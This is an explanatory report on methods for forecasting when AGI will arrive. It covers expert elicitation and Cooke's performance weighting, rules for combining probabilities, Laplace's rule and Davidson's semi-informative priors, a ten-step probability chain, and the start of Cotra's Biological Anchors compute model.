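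## Structured methods for eliciting and combining estimates

If a survey collects only dates, its readers can't tell which respondents copied theirs from somebody else. An interviewer who asks each expert for reasons is more likely to find out. Some researchers in public health, volcanology and other fields with scarce data therefore question experts using a planned procedure called expert elicitation. It can't give experts knowledge they lack, but it can bring out how uncertain they are and why, and sometimes measure how far to trust them.

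### Questioning the experts

*Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) reviews the method and its misuses, which include treating it as a cheap alternative to research. Morgan recommends elicitation only when the best available research does not provide enough knowledge to make a timely decision. Estimating when AGI will arrive meets that condition, but a government would be misusing the method if it questioned experts instead of paying anyone to measure what AI systems can do.

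Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) report in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that neither credentials nor colleagues' recommendations predict how well people judge uncertain facts. They advise choosing experts who differ in knowledge, age and experience. Panels usually have four to ten members, because one unusual answer can distort a smaller group and each person beyond about twelve adds very little. A panel on AGI might include a laboratory engineer, an academic who doubts current methods, an economist and someone who knows how chips are made.

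The organiser then gives everyone the same file of evidence, such as measured trends in AI capabilities and the best arguments on each side. Otherwise two experts may disagree only because one of them has seen METR's latest results.

The interviewer asks for extreme values before the median, because an expert who starts by saying "2040" tends to stay too close to it and may give a range of only 2035 to 2050. The interviewer first asks for the year by which she thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving, then for the year by which she thinks it has a 95% chance. Her second answer may be "never". The interviewer then asks her to imagine that AGI arrived well before her early year and to explain how that happened. If she can easily think of a plausible explanation, her range is too narrow and she should widen it. She then gives her median.

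Hanea and colleagues prefer asking experts for quantities, such as years, to asking for the probability of a one-off event. For AGI, that means giving experts fixed probabilities and asking by what year AGI is that likely to have arrived. This form of question produced earlier dates in AI Impacts' surveys.

The interviewer also writes down the expert's reasons and records her uncertainty in numbers. Morgan considers words alone inadequate for expressing uncertainty. For example, if two people call AGI by 2040 "likely", one may mean a 55% chance and the other 90%.

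Protocols differ most in what happens after the experts answer. The IDEA and SHELF protocols both let experts discuss their answers at length. IDEA then combines their individual estimates mathematically, while in SHELF the group tries to agree on one distribution. Discussion can bring out evidence that somebody missed, but it also lets a senior or confident person sway the others. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* reports that group sessions had both effects on experts questioned about risks to New Zealand bays.

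Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to show which protocol works best. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports a lack of evidence for almost every choice an organiser must make. So an organiser can defend these steps as sensible, but can't promise that they will make an estimate of AGI's arrival date more accurate.

### Cooke's classical model

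The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts before combining their answers. The analyst prepares at least ten or so "seed" questions from the experts' field whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. For example, in one study, 48 food safety experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

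For each seed question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If her probabilities are right, the truth should fall in each of the two middle ranges 45% of the time and in each of the two outer ranges 5% of the time.

Suppose she answers ten seed questions and the truth falls outside her 90% interval four times, twice on each side. The other six answers split evenly around her median. Her observed shares are 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, and Cooke measures how far they are from the expected shares with a quantity called relative entropy. For each range, the analyst multiplies the observed share by the natural logarithm of the observed share divided by the expected one, and then adds up the results:

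> 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.20 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.30 / 0.45) = 0.311

Multiplying this by twice the number of questions gives a test statistic of 20 × 0.311 = 6.22. The analyst compares it with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. If the expert's probabilities were right, she would do this badly or worse about 10% of the time, so her calibration score is about 0.10. A perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5 over many such tests.

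An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative the ranges are. Take a question whose possible answers run from 0 to 100. If the expert's 90% interval is 40 to 60 and her median is 50, she has put 45% of her probability into each of two ranges that cover only 10% of the scale. She has put 5% into each of two ranges that cover 40%. Her information score compares these probabilities with an even spread:

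> 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.10) + 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.40) = 1.15

An expert whose interval runs from 30 to 70 would score 0.55, so doubling the width roughly halves the score. Each expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her average information score. The table compares the expert above with two invented colleagues, assuming that each gives intervals of the same width on every question.

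| Expert | Misses in 10 | Calibration | 90% interval | Information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert above | 4 | 0.10 | 40 to 60 | 1.15 | 23% |
| A more cautious colleague | 1 | 0.68 | 30 to 70 | 0.55 | 76% |
| A more overconfident colleague | 6 | 0.002 | 40 to 60 | 1.15 | Under 1% |

The overconfident colleague loses almost all her influence through two extra misses, because calibration scores fall much faster than information scores rise. Cooke also sets a minimum calibration score and gives no weight to experts who fall below it. With that rule, an expert gets the best long-run score only by stating what she really believes. The analyst chooses the minimum that gives the panel's combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

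*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collected 49 studies that had used the method since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Only 140 of the experts had a calibration score of at least 0.05. The expert in the example, who missed four times when she should have missed once, would have outscored nearly three-quarters of all 530 experts.

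These differences might be due to luck, so Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times to create imaginary experts. If skill made no difference, the real panel's average calibration should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in only two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They also set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Weighted panels had better combined scores than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower forecasts, since average calibration was slightly worse (0.43 against 0.54).

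Cooke was testing his own method, and earlier tests that used other approaches gave mixed results. The tests also relied on additional seed questions, because the answers to the panels' actual questions were mostly still unknown. They show that skill carries over between similar seed questions, but an AGI panel would need it to carry over to the much less similar question of when AGI will arrive.

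### What could serve as seed questions for AGI

Cooke and colleagues suggest first identifying the measurement one would make if it were practical, then looking for similar measurements that someone has made but not published. For AGI, the ideal measurement would test an AI system on all the work of every desk occupation. An insurer might have tried this with one occupation, such as claims handling, and kept the results private. Experts could estimate what share of the tasks the system completed in that trial.

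| Possible seed question | When the analyst knows the answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Results of a firm's private trial of AI in one occupation | Immediately | Judging how well AI does a whole job |
| A new model's unpublished test scores | Immediately | Judging what current methods can do |
| METR's longest measured time horizon at the end of the year | Within months | Predicting near-term progress |
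| Years from first sale to wide use for an obscure older technology | Immediately | Judging delays in adoption |

The Forecasting Research Institute has already asked its panel to forecast AI time horizons, which METR measures. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The panel forecast the longest horizon at 80% success that any system would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median was already too low, and the experts' was only 18 minutes above the new record, with more than seven months left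 in the year.

That question would be an imperfect seed, because anyone who answered after 8 May could have looked up the new record. Like other seed questions from a period of fast progress, it would also give more weight to experts who expect fast progress, which would pull the estimated AGI date earlier. Those experts may understand AI better, or they may be optimists who happened to be right about this period. None of the questions in the table tests whether current methods can lead to AGI at all, which is what experts disagree about most.

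Researchers have used performance weights for even more distant questions. *The Social Cost of Carbon* uses a weighted expert distribution of economic growth for 2020 to 2300, with 99% of the probability between −0.88% and 5.1% a year. None of the participants will live to see the outcome for the full period. Using the weights means assuming that skill at the seed questions extends to forecasts spanning centuries, and an AGI panel would have to make a similar assumption.

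### Combining the answers

An analyst without seed questions still has to choose how to combine the experts' answers. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 2%, 10% and 60%. The table shows that the usual rules give very different results. Its last column shows the results if the most sceptical expert had said 0.01% instead of 2%.

| Rule | Combined probability | If 2% became 0.01% |
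|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24% | 23% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13% | 2.5% |

To get the geometric mean of odds, the analyst divides each probability by its complement, which gives odds of 0.020, 0.111 and 1.5. Their product is 0.0034, whose cube root is 0.15. Odds of 0.15 correspond to a probability of 0.15 / 1.15, or 13%.

The mean makes sense if one of the three experts has the right model of AI progress and nobody can tell which. Each then has a one-in-three chance of being right, and the chance of AGI by 2035 is 24%. The median limits the effect of extreme estimates, and would stay at 10% even if the expert who said 60% had said 99%. But it is also unaffected by how far the other two estimates are from the middle one, even though either of those experts may have the best evidence.

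The geometric mean of odds gives a lot of weight to extreme probabilities. That is reasonable if the sceptic has a strong reason to say 0.01%, but it badly distorts the result if she simply means "very unlikely". A single answer of 0% would make the combined estimate zero.

The rules also give different results when new evidence arrives. Suppose the experts learn of a result that is three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2035 as it is otherwise, so each triples her odds. Their probabilities rise to about 6%, 25% and 82%. Combining these by the geometric mean of odds gives 31%, the same as tripling the odds of the old combined 13%. The simple mean of the new probabilities is 38%, but tripling the odds of the old 24% gives 49%. They differ because the result is also a reason to give more weight to the expert who most expected it, and a simple mean still gives her only a third.

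All three rules can go wrong when experts hold separate evidence. Two colleagues might both start at 50%, and each might drop to 10% after seeing evidence the other hasn't. Any of these rules would give 10%. But each piece of evidence divides the odds by nine, so if the two pieces are independent, together they reduce the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. This is another reason to share evidence before asking for numbers.

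A combined figure can also hide a split between two camps. If five experts say 2% and five say 46%, their mean is 24%, the same as if all ten had said 24%. The split matters to a government because the camps may disagree about something it could pay to test, such as whether AI systems can learn from new experience. The result might move the estimate most of the way to 2% or 46%. Sarma and colleagues want experts' disagreements sorted into those about facts, models and values, because better evidence will resolve only some of them.

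Averaging experts' dates can mislead more than averaging their probabilities. Cooke and colleagues describe two experts whose 90% intervals are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely. If one expert is nearly sure that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032 and another is nearly sure that it will arrive between 2068 and 2072, the same calculation gives 2048 to 2052. Averaging their probabilities for each year instead keeps both periods and shows the gap between them.

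Averaging best guesses has also led to larger errors in practice. On the ground beef question, the average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to the true value of 200. Across the 49 studies, averaging medians typically produced an error 1.46 times as large as combining whole distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. AI Impacts avoids this problem because it averages researchers' whole curves.

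### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is the nearest thing to a structured elicitation on AGI. Murphy and colleagues describe monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public. The panel includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and the institute plans to run it for three years.

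The panel has several features of a good protocol. The institute chooses its experts rather than accepting whoever replies to a mass invitation, a practice Cooke and colleagues advise against. Its questions come with background material, past figures and criteria for settling them. Panelists also explain their forecasts, and the experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words of explanation in the first three rounds. Many of the questions concern the next few years. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, reports a round that covered company valuations, hiring and the building of large data centres.

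The institute also repeats some questions to see whether people have changed their minds. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these were the same people, a change in who replied can't explain the rise. That explanation is harder to rule out when results change between AI Impacts surveys, which invite a new sample each time.

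In the institute's June 2026 results, the conditional median year for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. In the same round, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance for 2028. Both groups put roughly two decades between that milestone and AGI, though the comparison is rough because only the AGI dates are conditional. The milestone could serve as a seed question, but most of the wait they expect comes after it, so doing well on that question would not show that a panelist can judge the longer period.

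The panel falls short of a full elicitation in other ways. Its headline figures are medians, which give every panelist equal weight regardless of their forecasting record. The published AGI dates lack the 5% and 95% points that Cooke's scoring uses. Rewards for accuracy could encourage care on the time-horizon question, which settles at the end of 2026, but they can do little for the AGI question, which may stay open until 2100, when most of the panelists will be dead. Until then, being wrong about AGI can affect only a panelist's reputation.

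### Elicited forecasts of energy costs

Energy researchers have been able to check elicited forecasts of technology against what happened. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019 and with forecasts from simple models that extend past data. Some models use Wright's law, where costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, and others use Moore's law, where costs fall by a fixed percentage each year.

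The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. Both methods underestimated progress. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by a climate research centre, the median forecasts were above the actual costs for five of the six technologies. For 2030, the experts again tended to give narrower ranges than the models.

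Meng and colleagues' results don't show that AGI will come sooner than experts expect. They cover only six technologies, and the same policies and markets lowered the cost of several of them at once, so these aren't six independent tests. The longest forecast covered only ten years. Meng and colleagues also warn against concluding that models beat experts in general. Their evidence of overconfidence is easier to apply, because it agrees with other reviews. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that actual outcomes too often fall outside experts' ranges. A reader of an expert estimate of AGI's arrival therefore has reason to widen its range in both directions.

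Social pressure may be one reason forecasts are cautious. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. AI researchers may similarly hesitate to predict an early date among sceptical colleagues, or a late date at a company where everyone expects AGI soon. Collecting forecasts privately before any discussion makes it easier to give either answer.

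*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts, instead of making a forecast, rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation has to be customised. The analyst then looks up how fast costs fell for earlier technologies with similar ratings. When researchers tested this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83 to 100% with the actual costs.

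AI experts could answer similar questions about AGI. An engineer who can't say when machines will do all of an accountant's work may still be able to say which of the accountant's tasks resemble ones that AI already does, and how often people have to correct AI's work on those. To turn her answers into a date, an analyst would need a record of how long comparable tasks took to automate.

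## Estimates from base rates and chains of steps

No such record exists for most kinds of work, but a forecaster can still calculate a date from simpler information. She can use the number of years people have tried to build AGI without success to estimate how likely they are to succeed in the next few years. She can also list everything that has to happen before AGI arrives, give each step a probability, and multiply the probabilities. Both calculations are short enough for a reader to see which assumption produced the answer.

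### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also covers things that have never happened. Suppose AGI has the same chance p of arriving in every year of research, but nobody knows what p is. Laplace would treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The rest follows in four steps:

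1. For a given p, the chance of n years in a row without AGI is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1).
3. In the same way, the average chance of n + m years without AGI is 1/(n + m + 1).
4. Dividing the third result by the second gives the chance that m more years pass without AGI after n already have: (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

Researchers usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so n, the number of years without AGI, is 70 in 2026. The chance of ten more years without AGI is 71/81, which leaves a 12.3% chance of AGI by 2036. The chance of AGI reaches 50% after another 71 years, so the median year is 2097.

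The rule uses only the count of past outcomes, so it can give absurd results. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of applying it to people's ages. A ten-year-old child, who has survived ten years out of ten, gets an 11/12 chance of living another year, while a man of 80 gets 81/82, even though the child is more likely to survive.

### Choosing a lower first-year chance

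In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, found two faults in applying Laplace's rule to AGI. Someone using the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, but ambitious research rarely succeeds that fast. The estimate also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. Counting in two-year periods instead of years lowers the ten-year figure to 83%, and counting in months raises it to 99%.

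His remedy is to choose the first-year chance, f, from other evidence. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains how this works. Laplace's rule gives the same results as pretending that researchers had already seen one success and one failure before they began. Davidson keeps the imaginary success but adds more imaginary failures. With 299 of them, f is 1/300, and after n real failures the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + n). Multiplying the chances of failure for each of the next m years cancels almost every term and leaves:

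> chance within m more years = 1 − (1/f + n − 1) / (1/f + n + m − 1)

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. The table applies the formula to the first ten years of AI research and to the next ten.

| First-year chance | AGI in the first ten years | AGI in 2027–2036, after 70 years without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
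| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure greatly lower the optimistic estimate in the first row but hardly change the pessimistic one in the last. Davidson concludes that these failures alone can't justify putting the probability of AGI by 2036 below 1%. Someone with an estimate that low must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take about a thousand years. The failures do limit optimism, though, because no value of f gives more than a 12.5% chance of AGI in the next ten years.

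A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* at the forum LessWrong objects that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and has no sensible probability. But a forecaster can work out the chance of success in the first year, 1957, from how long she would have expected the whole project to take. For example, even odds of success within 299 years correspond in the model to a first-year chance of 1/300.

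Some people think AGI may be impossible. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out how Laplace's rule changes when an event may be impossible. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) shows that the chance of a first success then falls with the square of the number of trials. A forecaster who in 1956 gave "never" a 50% chance and otherwise followed Laplace would now put the chance of AGI next year at 1 in 5,184 instead of 1 in 72. Davidson tried giving "never" a 20% chance. With a first-year chance of 1/300, this lowered his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. With a first-year chance of 1/10, the years without AGI raised "never" from 20% to 67%. He thought that was far too big a jump, and took it as a strong reason to prefer first-year chances below 1/20. Human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, which is a reason to give "never" little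 weight.

### Who picks the reference class

A forecaster gets her first-year chance from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to AGI to be informative. Davidson used four reference classes. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for the next ten years, using his values.

| Reference class | Davidson's evidence | First-year chance | AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
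| Ambitious, feasible technologies that a serious research field tried to build | 11 successes, with a median of 75 years | 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic) | 2.6% or 7.8% |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten projects, of which he expects fewer than 0.5 to succeed within ten years | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in all of history | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
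| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open ones solved each year | 1/170 | 4.0% |

He considers the first class the most informative, but its 11 members are all successes. The list leaves out any field that spent a century on a goal and gave up, so 75 years is too short for an ambitious project whose outcome nobody knows yet. His cautious figure of 1/300 partly corrects for this. The third class has very few members, and perhaps none whose effects compare with AGI's. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

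Davidson says he chose these classes because he could get numbers out of them, not because they were the most relevant. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three in either direction. Around 1/300, that range gives a 1.0% to 5.6% probability of AGI in the next ten years. A sceptic could go further and compare AGI with turning lead into gold, which people attempted for centuries. Davidson answers that most experts regard AGI as feasible in principle and that a large scientific field is working on it now.

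A forecaster can therefore largely determine the estimate by choosing the reference class. She can limit this influence by naming several classes and weighting them before calculating the estimate, so that readers can change the weights. She can also check the first-year chance by applying it to other technologies, as Davidson did in his second class. The chance is too high if it implies that several world-changing inventions should have arrived in the past ten years.

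The choice of start date matters less. Davidson also considered 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable. Starting then leaves only 26 failed years, and a first-year chance of 1/100 gives a 7.4% chance over the next ten years instead of 5.6%.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson's second version therefore treats each 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years as one attempt. This assumes that each doubling of total effort brings the same progress, whether from 100 researcher-years to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000.

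To keep the two versions comparable, he compared the growth of AI research with that of research in general. The US research workforce had grown by about 4.3% a year since 1930, which makes 4.2 attempts a year. From the number of published AI papers, he estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, which makes 10.5 attempts. Each year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.5 ordinary years, so the 70 years of failure become 174 and the ten years to 2036 become 25. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the formula gives 25/498, or 5.0%, nearly twice the 2.6% from calendar years.

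Davidson's third version counts increases in the computation used to train the largest AI system. That computation had been growing even faster, so this version gave the highest estimates. Looking ahead from 2020, his central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting researcher-years and 15% counting computation. The third estimate depends on how much more training computation will grow. In his conservative scenario, the most expensive training run up to 2036 would cost $100 million, but OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that.

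Davidson combined the three versions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. Overall, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He defined AGI as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6% if no such program existed by the end of 2025, and that is now the relevant figure.

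Sarma and colleagues say the method's central estimates range from the 2030s to the middle of this century. That doesn't fit a 20% chance by 2100, which puts the median after 2100, as Epoch AI also reports. Sarma and colleagues value the method mainly as a check, because detailed models of AI progress may all make the same mistake and base rates come from a different source.

### Adding what people can see

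Davidson asks readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956. Once a year she learns only how much effort and computation have gone into AI, and that AGI still doesn't exist. His 4.6% is a probability she might reasonably hold. It leaves out what AI systems can do, so forecasters should treat it as a starting probability and adjust it.

When she comes out and looks at today's systems, she should change her estimate according to how much more likely such systems are if AGI is coming by 2036 than if it isn't. A probability of 4.6% is odds of about 1 to 21, so she would have to think them 21 times as likely to reach 50%, and about five times as likely to reach 20%.

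People disagree about the size of that factor. METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled the speed of development inside Anthropic seems much more likely if AGI is close. But impressive results have misled people before. A forecaster who multiplied her odds by 21 on the day a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 would have made a large mistake. The evidence can also lower the estimate for the next few years. Davidson thought it should in 2021, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI.

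### Ten steps to transformative AGI

The base-rate method treats AGI as a single achievement. Davidson also tried splitting it into independent parts, which can lower the estimate a lot. Laplace's rule, applied in 2020, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. If AGI instead required three independent parts, and researchers had been trying and failing to achieve each one since 1956, each part would have a 20% chance, and the chance of achieving all three by 2036 would be 20% cubed, or 0.8%.

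Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) took this approach much further in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Sanders was then a research engineer at OpenAI. They defined transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already deployed on a large scale. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

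| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
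| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The step about running cost lowers the overall probability the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve by at most a factor of 100 within 15 years. AGI could meet the price only if it needed far less computation than they estimated for a brain, and they gave that a modest chance.

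### Why long chains give small numbers

If each of ten steps has a 60% chance, the chance of all ten is 0.6%. It is 2.8% at 70% per step, 11% at 80%, and 35% at 90%. A forecaster who thinks AGI is as likely as not would need to average 93% per step. Many people would hesitate to say 93% about anything to do with AI in 2043, and 80% sounds more modest, but ten answers of 80% amount to 89% confidence that AGI won't arrive by then. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they answer two objections to it.

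One objection is that people who estimate the probability of each step may forget to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of five steps has a 90% chance of success if it is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each step taken alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. But the steps tend to succeed or fail together, so the correct answer is half of 0.9⁵ plus half of 0.1⁵, or about 30%. Success in the first few steps is strong evidence that progress is fast, so if the first four succeed, the fifth has about a 90% chance.

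Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they made this adjustment. They expect companies to build chip factories and power stations much faster in a world on its way to AGI than they otherwise would, and their 46% already includes this. They also expect more regulation and a higher risk of war in such a world, since a country that sees a rival about to get AGI may attack. Conditioning on success can therefore lower some probabilities. This is a good reply for the later steps, but doesn't show that the adjustments were big enough.

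The second objection is that a chain leaves out alternative routes. If each of the first five steps had a second, independent and equally likely way to succeed, the total would rise from 0.4% to 3.6%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they kept the steps general to avoid this problem and assumed no particular algorithm. They firmly assume only that AGI by 2043 will run on electrically powered transistors from expensive factories, which few people would dispute.

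AI that helps with the remaining steps is a harder case. An early system too expensive to replace most workers might still design algorithms that cost less to run and need fewer chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that AI will speed up hardware much, because chips are close to physical limits on energy efficiency. Those limits don't apply in the same way to software, and forecasters who expect AGI soon base their forecasts mostly on AI improving its own software.

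### The steps three years later

Events since 2023 bear mostly on the first three steps. An Anthropic model has completed, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, so the 60% estimate for the algorithms now looks low. But about half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll still thought AGI needs a breakthrough. The second step is more uncertain, since Demis Hassabis said in April that today's systems do not learn continuously from new experience.

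The brain comparison behind the third step now looks doubtful. A leading AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so matching Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for one brain would take at least 100,000 chips. Companies use far fewer to run models that do hours of programming. Either brains need much less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought, or programming uses only a little of what brains can do. Davidson used a colleague's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for a brain, at least 100,000 times lower than theirs.

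None of this is much evidence about robots. Companies now spend far more on chips and data centres than they did in 2023, which makes the fifth step more likely. The passage of time makes little difference to the last five steps. If the risk of war is spread evenly over the 20 years, getting through the first three years without one raises the chance of avoiding it from 70% to only 74%.

The table shows how the result would change if such evidence led a reader to raise the first three probabilities to 90%, 70% and 50% and leave the rest unchanged. These invented values are deliberately generous. The table also shows the result if the event requires less.

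| Event by 2043 | Steps left out | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's probabilities | With the first three raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all work, cheaply and on a large scale | None | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| AI can do desk work at $25 an hour | Robots, mass production | 1.4% | 12% |
| AI can do desk work at any price | Robots, mass production, running cost | 9% | 24% |

The lower rows are rough, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the risks of derailment for the most demanding event. Even so, the definition of AGI affects the estimate more than the new evidence does. Going from the top row to the bottom multiplies their original figure by more than 20, while raising the first three probabilities multiplies it by eight. People who quote "less than 1%" as the chance of AGI by 2043 usually mean an easier event than the one Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated.

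These two methods give a forecaster a starting probability and a list of assumptions. The base rate is a few per cent for the next ten years, and she has to explain any large departure from it. The list shows which assumptions her explanation must address. For example, the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028 assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. That assumption excludes the risk of regulation and some of the risk of AI-caused delay, so a reader who takes those risks seriously should lower the estimate before comparing it with others.

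## Estimates from compute models and capability trends

A base rate leaves out how fast AI is improving. To include it, a forecaster can take a quantity that people have measured for several years, guess the level it must reach before AGI arrives, and calculate when it will get there at a given growth rate. Forecasters have done this mainly with the amount of computation companies use to train AI systems and the length of the tasks those systems can complete. They can measure the growth of both fairly well, but nobody has measured the level that AGI requires.

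### The Biological Anchors report

Ajeya Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Biological Anchors, is the best-known compute model. When Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, announced it, she asked readers not to circulate its key graphics widely, because it might contain errors and did not yet represent the funder's view. She wanted to know when an AI project could first afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method has four steps:

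1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020.
2. Lower that figure each year as algorithms improve.
3. Project how much computation the largest project could buy each year, as prices fall and budgets rise.
4. Find the year in which the project can buy as much as it needs.

Forecasters often combine the middle two steps. They multiply the computation a project can buy by the gain from better algorithms, and call the result effective compute. The forecast date is the year when effective compute reaches the requirement from the first step.

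Nobody knew the requirement, so Cotra used the human brain as evidence that a certain amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. People can count the computation behind a brain in very different ways. The table gives her six main estimates, or anchors, as Epoch AI summarises them. (Scott Alexander counts five.)

| Anchor | What it counts | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
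| Lifetime | Everything one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with a brain's processing power and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
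| Neural network, long horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six estimates are much too low. She thought the largest source of uncertainty was the delay before an AI in training gets feedback on its actions. Someone balancing a broom finds out within a second whether a movement helped, but someone running a company may wait a year. If AI has to learn mostly from slow feedback, training takes far more computation.

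She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half. She also assumed that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. If the requirement halves every two and a half years, the three rates add up to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year, so effective compute grows about 2.5-fold annually.

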